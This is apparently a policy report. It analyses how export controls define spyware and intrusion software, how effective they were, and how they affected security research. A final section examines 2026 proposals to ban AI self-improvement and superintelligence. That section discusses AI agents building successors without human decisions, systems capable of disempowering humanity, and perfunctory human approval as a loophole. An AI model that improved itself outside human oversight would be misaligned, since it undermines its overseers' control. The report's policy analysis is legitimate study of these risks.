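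Backup programs send out far more data but cause less difficulty, because people install them for that purpose and choose where the copies go. A backup company that stores the copies with a subcontractor might still have to name the subcontractor as a recipient.

The definition is also too narrow in some cases. An employer can install software that records its employees' screens and keystrokes without their knowledge, and the software is exempt because an administrator has agreed to it. A government could use the same exemption to watch people through computers that it administers, such as those in ministries and state universities. The maker of a network-monitoring system like Amesys's Eagle could also argue that the operator of the national network had given permission.

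The definition also does not cover sabotage, because a program can delete a dissident's files or plant false evidence without sending anything out. A vendor could also try to avoid the control by splitting its product, so that one program collects the data in a folder and an ordinary file-sharing program sends it.

The definition has two further difficulties as a basis for export control. First, permission depends on each use, so a penetration-testing tool that copies files is exempt on a client's network but not on a stranger's. An official has to decide on the export before either use. Second, controlling the software directly would restrict the exchange of malware samples. Bratus and colleagues, like the Wassenaar drafters, wanted to leave that exchange free, so their proposal would need a separate exemption for samples.

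### Complete commercial products

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) restricts which spyware American government agencies may use, but does not control exports. It defines "commercial spyware" as an "end-to-end software suite", supplied for commercial purposes, that enables a customer to gain remote access to a computer without the consent of its user, administrator or owner. The access must be intended to obtain the computer's content, record calls or other sound and video, or track its location.

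The definition treats FinFisher's implant, infection tools and console as one product, so officials do not have to classify each part. The words "end-to-end" exclude an exploit sold alone, and "commercial" excludes a tool that a government writes for itself. "Remote" excludes equipment that police connect to a seized phone. Bromley and Maletta divide surveillance tools into seven categories and conclude that the American definition covers only spyware, which leaves out systems like Eagle.

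A commercial penetration-testing suite may still meet the definition, because the wording concerns the capability to enter a computer without consent, which a suite can have even if the tester always gets permission. The order therefore exempts the use of spyware for testing, research, analysis, cybersecurity and the development of countermeasures. These exemptions cover activities, whereas the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software excludes specific products.

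The order does not ban all commercial spyware either. An agency must stop using a product if the agency determines that it poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. One sign of improper use is that a foreign government has used the product, or another product from the same vendor, to intimidate journalists or dissidents. Agencies also consider whether the vendor has cancelled the relevant contracts. The definition therefore only identifies which products agencies must investigate, and the decision depends on evidence about the vendor and its customers.

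A definition limited to complete products is easy to avoid if customers can assemble the parts themselves. Lin and Trachtman (2018), in *Using International Export Controls to Bolster Cyber Defenses*, discuss whether to control components or complete "intrusion delivery platforms". They note that export controls would not ordinarily restrict a truck tyre just because it fits a mobile missile launcher. But they think a control limited to platforms may be too narrow if a component is critical and buyers cannot easily find it or a substitute elsewhere.

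This weakness matters less for the executive order than it would for an export control. The order binds the issuing government's own agencies, and they are not allowed to avoid it by asking someone else to use the spyware for them. By contrast, a vendor that needed an export licence for a complete suite would have a commercial reason to sell the exploit, implant and console through separate companies.

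### Products designed for covert surveillance

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports defines "cyber-surveillance items" by their purpose. The term covers dual-use products that are "specially designed" to let someone watch people covertly through the data in computer or telecommunications systems, whether the product collects, monitors, extracts or analyses that data.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that "specially designed" means covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's development and design, though the product may have other uses. Surveillance is covert when a person cannot objectively expect it. Products used purely for billing, marketing or network security fall outside the definition. Ordinary cameras in public places are also excluded because they do not take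 data from an information or telecommunication system.

According to Bromley and Maletta, the definition covers all seven of their categories, including systems that intercept traffic on a network. Unlike the Wassenaar definition, it excludes intrusion software that modifies systems, according to Akin Gump's summary of the guidelines, so sabotage is again not covered. The Wassenaar entries remain on the EU's control list, and the definition mainly extends controls to surveillance products that are not on the list.

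Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation contains a catch-all control, under which an unlisted item can require a licence because of its expected use. A national authority can require a licence by telling an exporter that an unlisted cyber-surveillance item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that is "aware" of such an intention must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. The EU's guidelines say that awareness means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, not just a theoretical risk, but the exporter has to take steps to find out whether such misuse is intended.

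Suppose an Italian company sells a system for storing telephone records, and the system is not on the control list. If the company learns that a foreign police force wants to use the system to find protesters, it must tell the Italian authorities. It would not have to report a sale to a telephone company that needs the system only for billing.

SIPRI, the institute that published Bromley and Maletta's paper, suggested in October 2024 that the catch-all control might also cover services that trick telephone companies' servers into revealing a customer's location. It also mentioned vulnerability scanners, which organisations use to find weaknesses in their own systems but which attackers can use too. Scanners seem unlikely to qualify under the guidelines, since their main purpose is network security. Facial recognition is harder to classify because people may not expect software to identify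 them, even when the cameras are in plain view.

This approach protects ordinary security products better than the Wassenaar wording does, because few of their makers set out to watch people secretly. However, it requires officials to establish a maker's purpose. Under the guidelines, exporters should treat marketing for covert surveillance as a warning sign, but a vendor can easily advertise a surveillance product as network security instead. The expected use is also hard to prove, since a police force that plans to spy on journalists will probably tell the vendor that it is pursuing criminals.

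Governments appear to have hardly used the catch-all control. In September 2025 Bromley and Maletta knew of no report that a member state had used it to require a licence, or that a company had notified a state of a possible need for one. Such cases may have gone unreported, because governments publish little about individual licensing decisions. SIPRI thought exporters were unclear about how to apply the control. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the final guidelines did not include the case studies.

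Member states may adopt a stricter version, under which an exporter needs a licence if it has grounds to suspect misuse. Five had done so by October 2024, according to Bromley and Maletta. By May 2026 nine had, and Belgium had in part, according to a notice of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Italy was among the nine, but France, Germany and Greece were not. The European Commission (2026) has since begun evaluating the whole regulation. Yang (2026) reports in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control* that the evaluation will examine the controls on cyber-surveillance.

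### Named companies

The US government can also restrict a company without defining its product. The Entity List names people and organisations that the government believes are acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone sending them items covered by the listing needs a licence, even if the items would not otherwise require one.

In November 2021 the Commerce Department listed the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru, along with one company each in Russia and Singapore. In July 2023 it added four companies in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary that were connected with the spyware makers Intellexa and Cytrox. According to Bromley and Maletta, the department said the companies had supplied spyware, cyber tools or exploits that others used to gain unauthorised access to information systems.

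A listing restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. It can make it harder for NSO to get the computers and software it needs, but it does not directly stop NSO from selling spyware to a foreign government. A researcher who studies the techniques NSO uses is unaffected, unless the research involves sending controlled items to a listed company.

This precision depends on the government knowing whom to list. It usually learns of a company's conduct only after someone has misused the company's product, and by then the owners may be able to move the business to a new company. A listing also gives other companies less guidance than a general definition would, because they cannot be sure which of their own sales would lead to a listing.

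### Approved recipients

Lin and Trachtman argue that a broad definition of controlled software does less harm if governments approve many trustworthy recipients in advance. Companies could then exchange tools with approved subsidiaries, business partners and customers without applying for a licence each time. Police and intelligence agencies could also qualify for approval.

Under the proposal, a recipient would have to meet three conditions to become a "verified end user". First, it would undergo an investigation of its safeguards and intended use, and sign a contract not to disclose the software unlawfully. Second, it would accept monitoring and audits by the exporting country's government or by auditors that government had approved. Third, the recipient's own government would have to agree to enforce the duty of confidentiality and not to interfere with it.

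The proposal builds on existing American rules. An exception for encryption products already favours subsidiaries of American companies, and another programme approves particular recipients in China and India. ACE, the later exception for cybersecurity exports, also favours certain recipients. Lin and Trachtman would go further and examine each recipient individually.

Their system would suit a multinational company better than a freelance researcher. A company can pay for audits and keep records of who has access to its tools. A student who finds one flaw in a foreign company's product would be unlikely to complete an investigation before reporting it, although the 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure would now cover the report.

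The third condition would be the hardest to enforce. A government that wants spyware could order an approved company on its territory to hand over the software and tell no one. Lin and Trachtman suggest that exporters could hide marks in their programs so that investigators could trace a later attack to the recipient that leaked the code. They acknowledge that a government aware of the marks could try to remove them.

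### Israel's draft of 2016

Israel is home to 11 of the 43 spyware producers that Bromley and Maletta identified, more than any other country. Israeli law already followed the Wassenaar list, but in January 2016 the defence ministry published a draft order that would have extended controls to intrusion software itself and to some exploits and unpublished flaws. Israeli security companies objected, and within months the ministry abandoned the draft and kept to the Wassenaar list.

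The draft would have closed an obvious gap by covering implants like FinFisher's. But it still defined software by technique, and its definition would also have covered researchers' samples and exploits. American companies were complaining at the time that the controls were too broad, and the draft would have made them broader.

### The approaches compared

Several of these instruments combine approaches. The executive order, for example, has criteria for consent, the completeness of the product and the vendor's record.

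| What the approach depends on | Where it appears | Main fault | How a vendor could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Wassenaar text; Israel's draft | Covers defenders who use the same techniques | Under the Wassenaar text, sell the product openly to the public |
| Effect | Exfiltration software, as defined by Bratus and colleagues | Misses sabotage and may cover crash reports | Collect the data with one program and send it with another |
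| Consent | Exfiltration software; executive order | Can miss monitoring by whoever administers the device | Get the administrator's permission instead of the target's |
| Completeness of product | Executive order | Misses exploits and implants sold separately | Sell the parts through different companies |
| Purpose | EU definition of cyber-surveillance items | Misses general-purpose products that governments use for repression | Design and advertise the product as network security |
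| User or supplier | EU catch-all control; Entity List; verified end users | Depends on information that officials and exporters may not have | Use an intermediary or start a new company |

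## Did the controls restrain spyware, and did they harm security research?

European governments refused some exports of intrusion tools under the new controls, but also licensed surveillance exports to governments with records of abuse. There is no good evidence that the trade as a whole shrank. The documented harm to security research is much smaller than American companies predicted in 2015, though the evidence is limited.

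### Licences and refusals in the EU

The best figures come from the EU, whose member states report licensing decisions to the European Commission. Bromley and Maletta collected the figures for 2015 to 2022. The table's second column counts licences for systems that create, direct or deliver intrusion software. The third counts refusals for all listed surveillance items, including equipment for intercepting phone calls.

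| Year | Licences for intrusion-software systems | Refusals for all surveillance items |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | No figure |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34, including 13 for intrusion-software systems |
| 2018 | 13 | No figure |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |

The 13 refusals in 2017 are the strongest sign of restraint in these figures. If the 16 licences do not include refused applications, officials turned down 13 of 29 requests, or 45 percent. By comparison, the US Commerce Department refused less than 1 percent of applications of all kinds in fiscal year 2013. But the refusals may have concerned only a few companies, and a refused customer could have bought a similar tool elsewhere.

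Member states received 18 applications for intrusion software in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). For all surveillance items, they issued 293 licences that year and refused 13, about 4 percent of their decisions. In 2023 they had issued 330 and refused 20, about 6 percent. Officials may have become more lenient, or exporters may have learned not to apply for sales that officials would refuse.

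The number of licences is a poor measure of sales. An individual licence covers one exporter and one customer, while a "global" licence can cover several products and many countries. If a government replaced a global licence with individual ones, the count would rise even if the company sold less. The 2022 figure counts applications instead of licences, which may explain part of the rise from 11 to 20. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for that year.

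The figures do not identify the products either. Bromley and Maletta suspect that some of the licences were for advanced penetration-testing tools or exploits. The 13 refusals in 2017 could therefore include defensive products. If so, they are partly evidence that the controls harmed security work.

Readers also usually cannot match products with destinations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), the Commission told governments in its January 2024 guidelines to list the two separately. A reader can learn that someone applied to export intrusion software and that someone applied to export a surveillance item to Azerbaijan, but not whether it was the same application. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies exported these items that fuller data might identify them.

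Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU governments for their data. Seven supplied it, others had nothing to report, and 12 refused or did not answer. Those 12 included France, Germany, Greece, Spain and Italy. Italy has more spyware makers than any other EU country.

The controls took effect in the EU only at the end of 2014, so even complete data would include no earlier licence counts for comparison. The counts also omit sales that vendors gave up because they expected a refusal, and sales they made without applying for a licence.

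### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Italian and German authorities eventually acted against the two companies whose products did most to prompt the control on intrusion software. In spring 2016, Italy's economic development ministry revoked the global licence that had let Hacking Team sell its spyware to dozens of countries. The company then had to seek approval for each sale outside the EU. The licensing system let the ministry restrict the company, but the ministry had granted the global licence itself and revoked it only after leaked documents exposed the company's customers.

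In Germany, civil society groups filed a criminal complaint against FinFisher in 2019. The company became insolvent in 2022, and in May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without the necessary licence. Prosecutors could bring this charge only because the export required a licence, so the case is evidence that the controls had some force. It also suggests that enforcement was slow, since the alleged contract dated from 2015.

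The French case against Amesys shows that prosecutors can also act without export controls. A Paris court indicted four Amesys executives in 2021 for complicity in torture, according to Human Rights Watch. The charges, which the executives deny, concern surveillance in Libya and Egypt in the late 2000s and early 2010s.

### Exports that governments approved

Human Rights Watch found from Bulgarian records that one or more companies had exported intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities' use of such tools against journalists and civil society. The Bulgarian ministry replied that it does not allow exports that conflict with the country's human rights commitments, but would not discuss the details, citing commercial secrecy. Bromley and Maletta also cite a press report that the Greek government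 had admitted licensing the export of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar.

A European Parliament committee concluded in May 2023 that several member states had export procedures but did not follow them. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports that the committee considered the Greek rules fairly robust in principle but thought later amendments had weakened them.

EU law leaves room for such approvals. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) explains that the regulation requires a human rights assessment only for exports to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies. A sale to a private company that runs spyware for a government might therefore escape scrutiny. In many countries an exporter can also challenge a refusal in court, where officials may have to show a risk that the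 customer would use the product in serious abuses. That risk is harder to show for spyware than for weapons, because the connection between the product and the abuse is often less direct.

### Pegasus and the map of spyware makers

The largest spyware scandal since 2013 concerned Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified 36 surveillance networks that used NSO's spyware. Six of the countries it suspected of using it, including Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, had histories of using spyware against dissidents, journalists and other civilians, according to Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens*. In 2021 journalists reported that several EU governments were also customers, and Korzak notes that the European Parliament's committee found that some of their uses of Pegasus violated EU law.

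The European cases do not show that EU licensing officials failed to apply the Wassenaar controls. Governments that bought Pegasus were importing it, and the controls do not cover purchase or use. EU law also does not normally require a licence to send spyware between member states, because the EU has not put the 2013 entries on its short list of items that need a licence for such transfers.

Bromley and Maletta's map of the industry in August 2025 shows 43 spyware makers in 18 states. By their figures, 25 of the makers are in Wassenaar states and 18 are not. Israel, which is not a member, has 11. Italy has nine, India has five, and no other state has more than two.

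However, these numbers may overstate how much membership matters. Israel, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members, but all five use the Wassenaar or EU list in their own law. On paper, the controls should therefore apply to every maker on the map except the two in China. Korzak considers Israel's controls on intrusion software less strict than the 2013 agreement. Such differences in national law, and in how officials apply it, probably explain more of the continuing trade than gaps in membership do.

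The map covers only one moment, so it cannot show whether the controls shrank the industry. It may also undercount companies in China and Russia, where Bromley and Maletta had fewer sources.

### Moving abroad and selling through the cloud

A vendor can avoid a strict licensing authority by moving. FinFisher reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement after the controls appeared. Bromley and Maletta add that other companies stayed and tried to comply. One European maker of network-surveillance systems saw an advantage in the controls because a licensed company could hope for more political and economic support from its government.

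Vendors can also offer spyware as a cloud service. Suppose a company keeps the operator's console on a server in its own country, and a foreign police force uses it through a web browser. The implant on the target's phone needs no licence, and the police never download the console. Bromley and Brockmann report that governments disagree about whether such access is an export and who the exporter is. In a country that counts only downloads as exports, the company could sell a complete spyware service without exporting anything that needs a licence.

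Hackers for hire are harder still to control, because they break into the target's device themselves and may send the customer only what they find. Germany requires licences for technical support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported, and that rule may cover some of this work. One government official told Bromley and Brockmann that laws other than export controls might suit such services better.

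### HP's withdrawal from Pwn2Own

The best-documented harm to security research concerns Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for hacking widely used products such as phones and web browsers. Through its Zero Day Initiative, the computer company HP bought every flaw contestants demonstrated and immediately sent the details to the manufacturers. Before the main contest of 2015, the organisers warned entrants to ask their lawyers whether their exploits needed an export authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*.

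That September, HP withdrew its sponsorship of the mobile-phone hacking contest planned for Tokyo in November. In the announcement *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, conference organiser Ruiu (2015) called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. HP blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. HP would want to send details of a flaw to a foreign manufacturer the same day a contestant demonstrated it.

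HP had reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice. Jewel Timpe, its senior manager for threat research, would not confirm the figure to Threatpost, but Dragos Ruiu, the organiser, insisted it was "not a joke". Timpe described the withdrawal as a "business and legal risk decision" and did not mention a refused licence. HP still intended to enter the next contest in Vancouver, because it found Canada's version of the controls much clearer than Japan's. The harm therefore came partly from how Japan had applied the common Wassenaar text.

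It also seems to have been temporary. Ruiu planned to hold the Tokyo contest with other sponsors, and the Zero Day Initiative, by then part of the security company Trend Micro, was running it there in 2017. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, registration closed on 30 October, more than a month before the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure. That exemption therefore cannot explain the contest's return.

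### Other effects on researchers

The British researcher who left exploits out of an academic paper in 2015 is another documented case. Even after the amendments, some uncertainty remains. In January 2026 a company representative told Bromley and Brockmann that it was still unclear how the controls apply to testers who find flaws and write exploits for a client. Such work does not always lead to vulnerability disclosure, so the 2017 exemption may not cover it. The British guidance of August 2015 is still the only national document devoted to the entries on intrusion software.

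A company that exports exploits had less difficulty with the rules because officials at its national licensing authority explained them directly. A small testing firm or a freelance researcher may not have such contacts.

The total harm from cases like these cannot be estimated. Researchers who decide not to share a flaw usually do so privately, and any refused licences for defensive work would be hidden in the EU totals, which do not separate testing tools from spyware. In the Commission's enforcement figures, member states reported 270 infringements and 144 penalties in 2024, but these cover dual-use items of every kind.

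### Predicted and actual licence numbers

Microsoft and Google each predicted that they would need thousands of licences under the American draft. The whole EU recorded 90 licences for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2021. The difference is so large that the companies' estimates look exaggerated. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update* describes how many of the comments on the draft relied on hypothetical scenarios.

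But the companies mainly counted technical discussions and reports of flaws, whereas the European figures are for systems, and one global licence can cover many transfers. The European rules were also milder than the American draft, and the EU probably had far fewer affected companies.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure explains little of the difference, because it did not exist until December 2017. The EU recorded only 48 licences from 2015 to 2017, while the technology clause still applied in full.

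Compliance is harder to assess. The European licence count may be low because researchers ignored the clause or because European officials read it narrowly, and the licence counts are consistent with both explanations. VMware kept receiving flaw reports from Europe, which might suggest that researchers ignored the clause.

### The cost of the delay

The American controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement. Korzak argues that the dispute left the original human rights concerns "muted for several years" in the United States, while objections about cybersecurity dominated. The dispute also created a long gap between American and European rules and, in Korzak's view, held back international progress on controlling spyware.

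The reaction to Citizen Lab's findings in 2018 supports this view. Bill Marczak, who wrote the study, recommended export controls with humanitarian restrictions. Axios replied that the previous attempt had been "ultimately a disaster" and that the security industry was "still stinging" from it. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, suggested sanctions against misbehaving countries instead. In the EU, by contrast, human rights remained central to the export law reform completed in 2021. Governments and campaigners there largely agreed that the law should include human rights provisions, but argued about how strong they should be.

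The delay probably let few American spyware sales go ahead, because only one of the 43 makers on Bromley and Maletta's map is in the United States. The loss of American pressure on other governments and foreign vendors may have mattered more. When the United States did apply that pressure, it relied heavily on measures against named companies. The Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List less than two weeks after publishing its 2021 rule on intrusion software, and in 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected with Intellexa.

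Bromley and Maletta write that these measures are widely credited with significantly affecting the companies concerned. NSO has tried to get off the list but reportedly had not succeeded as of May 2025.

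## Would current proposals to ban AI self-improvement cover routine machine learning?

None of the main proposals made in 2026 clearly bans a student's overnight search for better training settings, but most would probably apply to AI agents that build a successor without any human decision. It is often unclear from the published wording whether the proposals cover work between these extremes. Only a British bill comes with a detailed public definition of automated AI research, and that definition depends on what counts as a person's approval.

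### The proposals

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to ban self-improving models. On 29 September, *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) described his planned Human Control Over AI Act, based on a summary Khanna had shared with CNBC. The act would outlaw recursively self-improving models and models that alter their main goals, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Both would stay illegal until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency approves the activity, so the ban could become a licensing system. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, focusing on those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

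A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in general, and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has set rules. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September without releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled it on 23 September. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

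The British bill would make both superintelligence and automated AI research crimes. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

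The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan, would monitor AI self-improvement rather than ban it. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

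AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Wording made public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Ban self-improving models until an agency approves; license training and deployment | Press accounts of Khanna's summary | Planned, as of 29 September 2026 |
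| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI development | Sponsors' summary | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban superintelligence and automated AI research | ControlAI's draft | Introduced as a private member's bill |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | Measure only | Sponsor's announcement | Introduced in the House |
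| Civil society statement | Urge governments to set a common limit | Full text | No legal force |

The American bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Five cases

Five kinds of work can show where each definition draws its line:

- **Student's search.** A student runs a hyperparameter search overnight to find good settings for a small image classifier.
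- **Architecture search.** A company uses a program to find a better network design for one of its products.
- **Coding assistant.** An engineer asks an AI assistant to write code for training a model, and reads the code before running it.
- **Approved data.** A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, writes and filters training data for its successor. People approve each step.
- **Unsupervised agents.** AI agents propose, test and adopt changes to a successor's training. No person decides anything along the way.

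The student's search, the architecture search and the coding assistant are routine machine learning. Most supporters of a ban have the unsupervised agents in mind. The approved data is harder to classify, because an AI system is helping to build its successor but people remain formally in charge.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Khanna's summary applies to models that "recursively self-improve". Read strictly, this means a model that changes itself, for example by rewriting its own weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. None of the five cases fits that description, since the student's search program improves a classifier rather than itself, and even the unsupervised agents change only their successor.

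A court or agency would therefore have to decide what the "self" is. It could be one trained model, a product line in which each version replaces the last, or a company's whole research operation, including its models, staff and computers. If the "self" is the product line, the ban covers the unsupervised agents and perhaps the approved data. If it is the whole company, the ban could also cover the coding assistant whenever an engineer uses it to help build its next version.

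Even the widest of these readings would not cover two companies that each use the other's model to design their own next model. Each gain would speed up the next, but neither company's models would be improving themselves. The companies would not need an agreement to do this, since they could buy access to each other's products.

Khanna's summary is similarly unclear about whether human approval would exempt a model from the ban. The words "on their own" clearly apply to models that change their objectives or controls, but they may not apply to self-improvement. If they don't, the ban could cover a model even if people have approved every change. The summary also refers to an agency approving "the activity", which suggests that the ban targets a process rather than a kind of model. That would make better sense of the unsupervised agents, but the summary does not describe the process.

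Brad Sherman, another Democratic congressman from California, used similar language in a June 2026 amendment to a House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would widen one of the bill's terms to include an AI process that "may possess" certain properties. It lists "recursively self-improving AI" among the "indicator properties of ambition", along with hacking and deception. This makes the rule harder to apply, because ambition is at least as difficult to establish as self-improvement. A student's search program has no ambition in any ordinary sense, but a group of agents that efficiently builds a stronger successor because its operators told it to may not have any either.

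The civil society statement describes its subject only as "AI that improves itself" and leaves the threshold to governments, which is reasonable in a political appeal. The signatories complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to build on those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders can verify. But that threshold would have to serve as the definition of prohibited self-improvement, and the statement gives no starting value for it.

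People also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is already happening. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use" of it, which treats it as something companies can already use. Mark Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also signed the statement. But Anthropic's research institute wrote "We are not there yet" in a text that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The two may well agree about what happens at Anthropic and differ only about what to call it. If a law used the term without defining it, a company could defend itself by arguing, as Anthropic does, that recursive self-improvement has not yet been reached.

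### Bans on a level of capability

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence however it is built. A system would be illegal if it met either of two definitions. The first covers a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone can easily modify to have such capabilities. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

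Neither definition would cover the student's classifier, because it only sorts images. Neither would cover an architecture search unless the resulting network was itself superintelligent. In this respect, a limit on capability protects routine machine learning better than a limit on methods. The 2013 Wassenaar text instead defined intrusion software by technique, so it covered defenders who used the same techniques as spies.

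The words "match or exceed" could make the permanent ban much broader than its name suggests. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, or how many tasks make a "broad range". Current models already outperform the average adult at translation, programming and many academic examinations, so on a literal reading some products already on sale could count as artificial superintelligence. Fortune describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which would be a higher but still vague threshold.

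The phrase "can easily be modified" adds to the difficulty. After a company releases a model that falls below the limit, a customer may raise its performance with further training or better tools. The company would need to predict such improvements before release.

The definitions also miss self-improvement below the permanent ban's limit, which supporters of a ban on self-improvement want to stop. Suppose unsupervised agents start with a model well below human level and improve it a little each week. The permanent ban allows this until a system crosses the limit, and by then it may be improving too fast for anyone to intervene.

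The temporary pause might fill this gap. According to Fortune, it would apply to developing the most advanced systems, so it would probably cover both the unsupervised agents and the approved data, regardless of how much of the work people do. But the sponsors' summary does not define "advanced AI development", so an engineer who uses a coding assistant to train a medium-sized language model could not tell from it whether to stop.

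### The British definition of automated research

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is far more detailed. It names "automated AI research and development" as a precursor to superintelligence and makes intentionally engaging in it an offence. Individuals could face up to life in prison, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

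The draft avoids the problem of the "self" by not using the word. It covers the objective of enabling AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". The two companies could not avoid the ban by using each other's models, since it does not matter which AI system does the research or which one benefits.

The draft's examples of such research include choosing architectures and training methods, training and optimising models, generating training data, and running whole research projects. Whether a system acts with material autonomy depends on two conditions:

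**Material autonomy = I ∧ ¬P**

- I: the system determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- P: a natural person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage".

Under this formula, an AI system can lawfully do almost all of the work if people approve the direction and design beforehand. Whether the formula covers routine machine learning depends on what counts as approval.

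The student's hyperparameter search could simply try every combination of settings on a list. With three step sizes and four network sizes, it would train the classifier 12 times and keep the best result. This program is probably not an AI system under the draft, which requires a system to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A more sophisticated search uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. That program might qualify as an AI system, and it does influence the classifier's design.

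The student still has two good defences. The first is that the student set the range of values and the scoring rule, which a court could treat as specifying the method in advance. The second is that the draft covers only objectives that would make superintelligence "significantly more likely or significantly more feasible", and a slightly better image classifier would not. The second defence works only if a court applies this condition to the student's own project, rather than deciding that automated AI research as a whole meets it and that any project of that kind is therefore covered.

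The draft lists the generation and selection of architectures as examples of AI research, so a company running an architecture search has less room to argue that its work is not AI research. Its engineers choose the building blocks and the scoring rule, and the program then puts together a design that none of them has seen. The clause leaves unclear whether choosing the building blocks counts as approving the design. If it does, the search lacks material autonomy. If the engineers must instead approve each candidate before the program tests it, the search becomes pointless, because it may test thousands. A company designing a network for a phone camera could again argue that its project does not bring superintelligence closer, but a company designing its next frontier model could not.

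In the coding assistant case, the engineer decides what to train and reads the assistant's code before running it. A person has therefore approved the method in advance, so the clause probably does not apply. This is less certain if the engineer asks for "whatever training method works best" and starts the run without reading the code.

The draft's list includes generating data to improve an AI system. But when people approve each step, the frontier model does not act with material autonomy, so the clause does not cover the work. This holds even if the approval is a formality, for example if a model writes ten million training examples and an employee approves them all after looking at 20.

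ControlAI evidently knew about this problem, because another clause of the same draft requires officials to disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when deciding whether a system can do something dangerous "independently". The draft does not apply this language to automated research, where it may matter even more.

The unsupervised agents are the clearest case, because they choose the methods without anyone's approval. The company could not avoid the offence by having a director sign a general plan in January, because the draft requires approval before each material stage. But the clause does not define "material stage", so the company could try to argue that a year of small changes is a single stage.

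Other parts of the draft can also apply to people who work on AI. It prohibits activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a system's ability to do certain dangerous things by itself, such as breaking into computers or manipulating people. If the approved data taught the successor to find and exploit security flaws, the company could commit an offence even though people had approved every step. A company making a defensive security product could face the same problem if it trained a model to attack customers' systems in authorised tests. Under the draft, people charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not use the defence that their work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

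The definition of automated research also covers designing, verifying and optimising hardware intended mainly for AI. If a company designing such chips uses a program that learns where to place components, and its engineers approve only the finished layout, that could be automated AI research on a literal reading, even though the company trains no language model.

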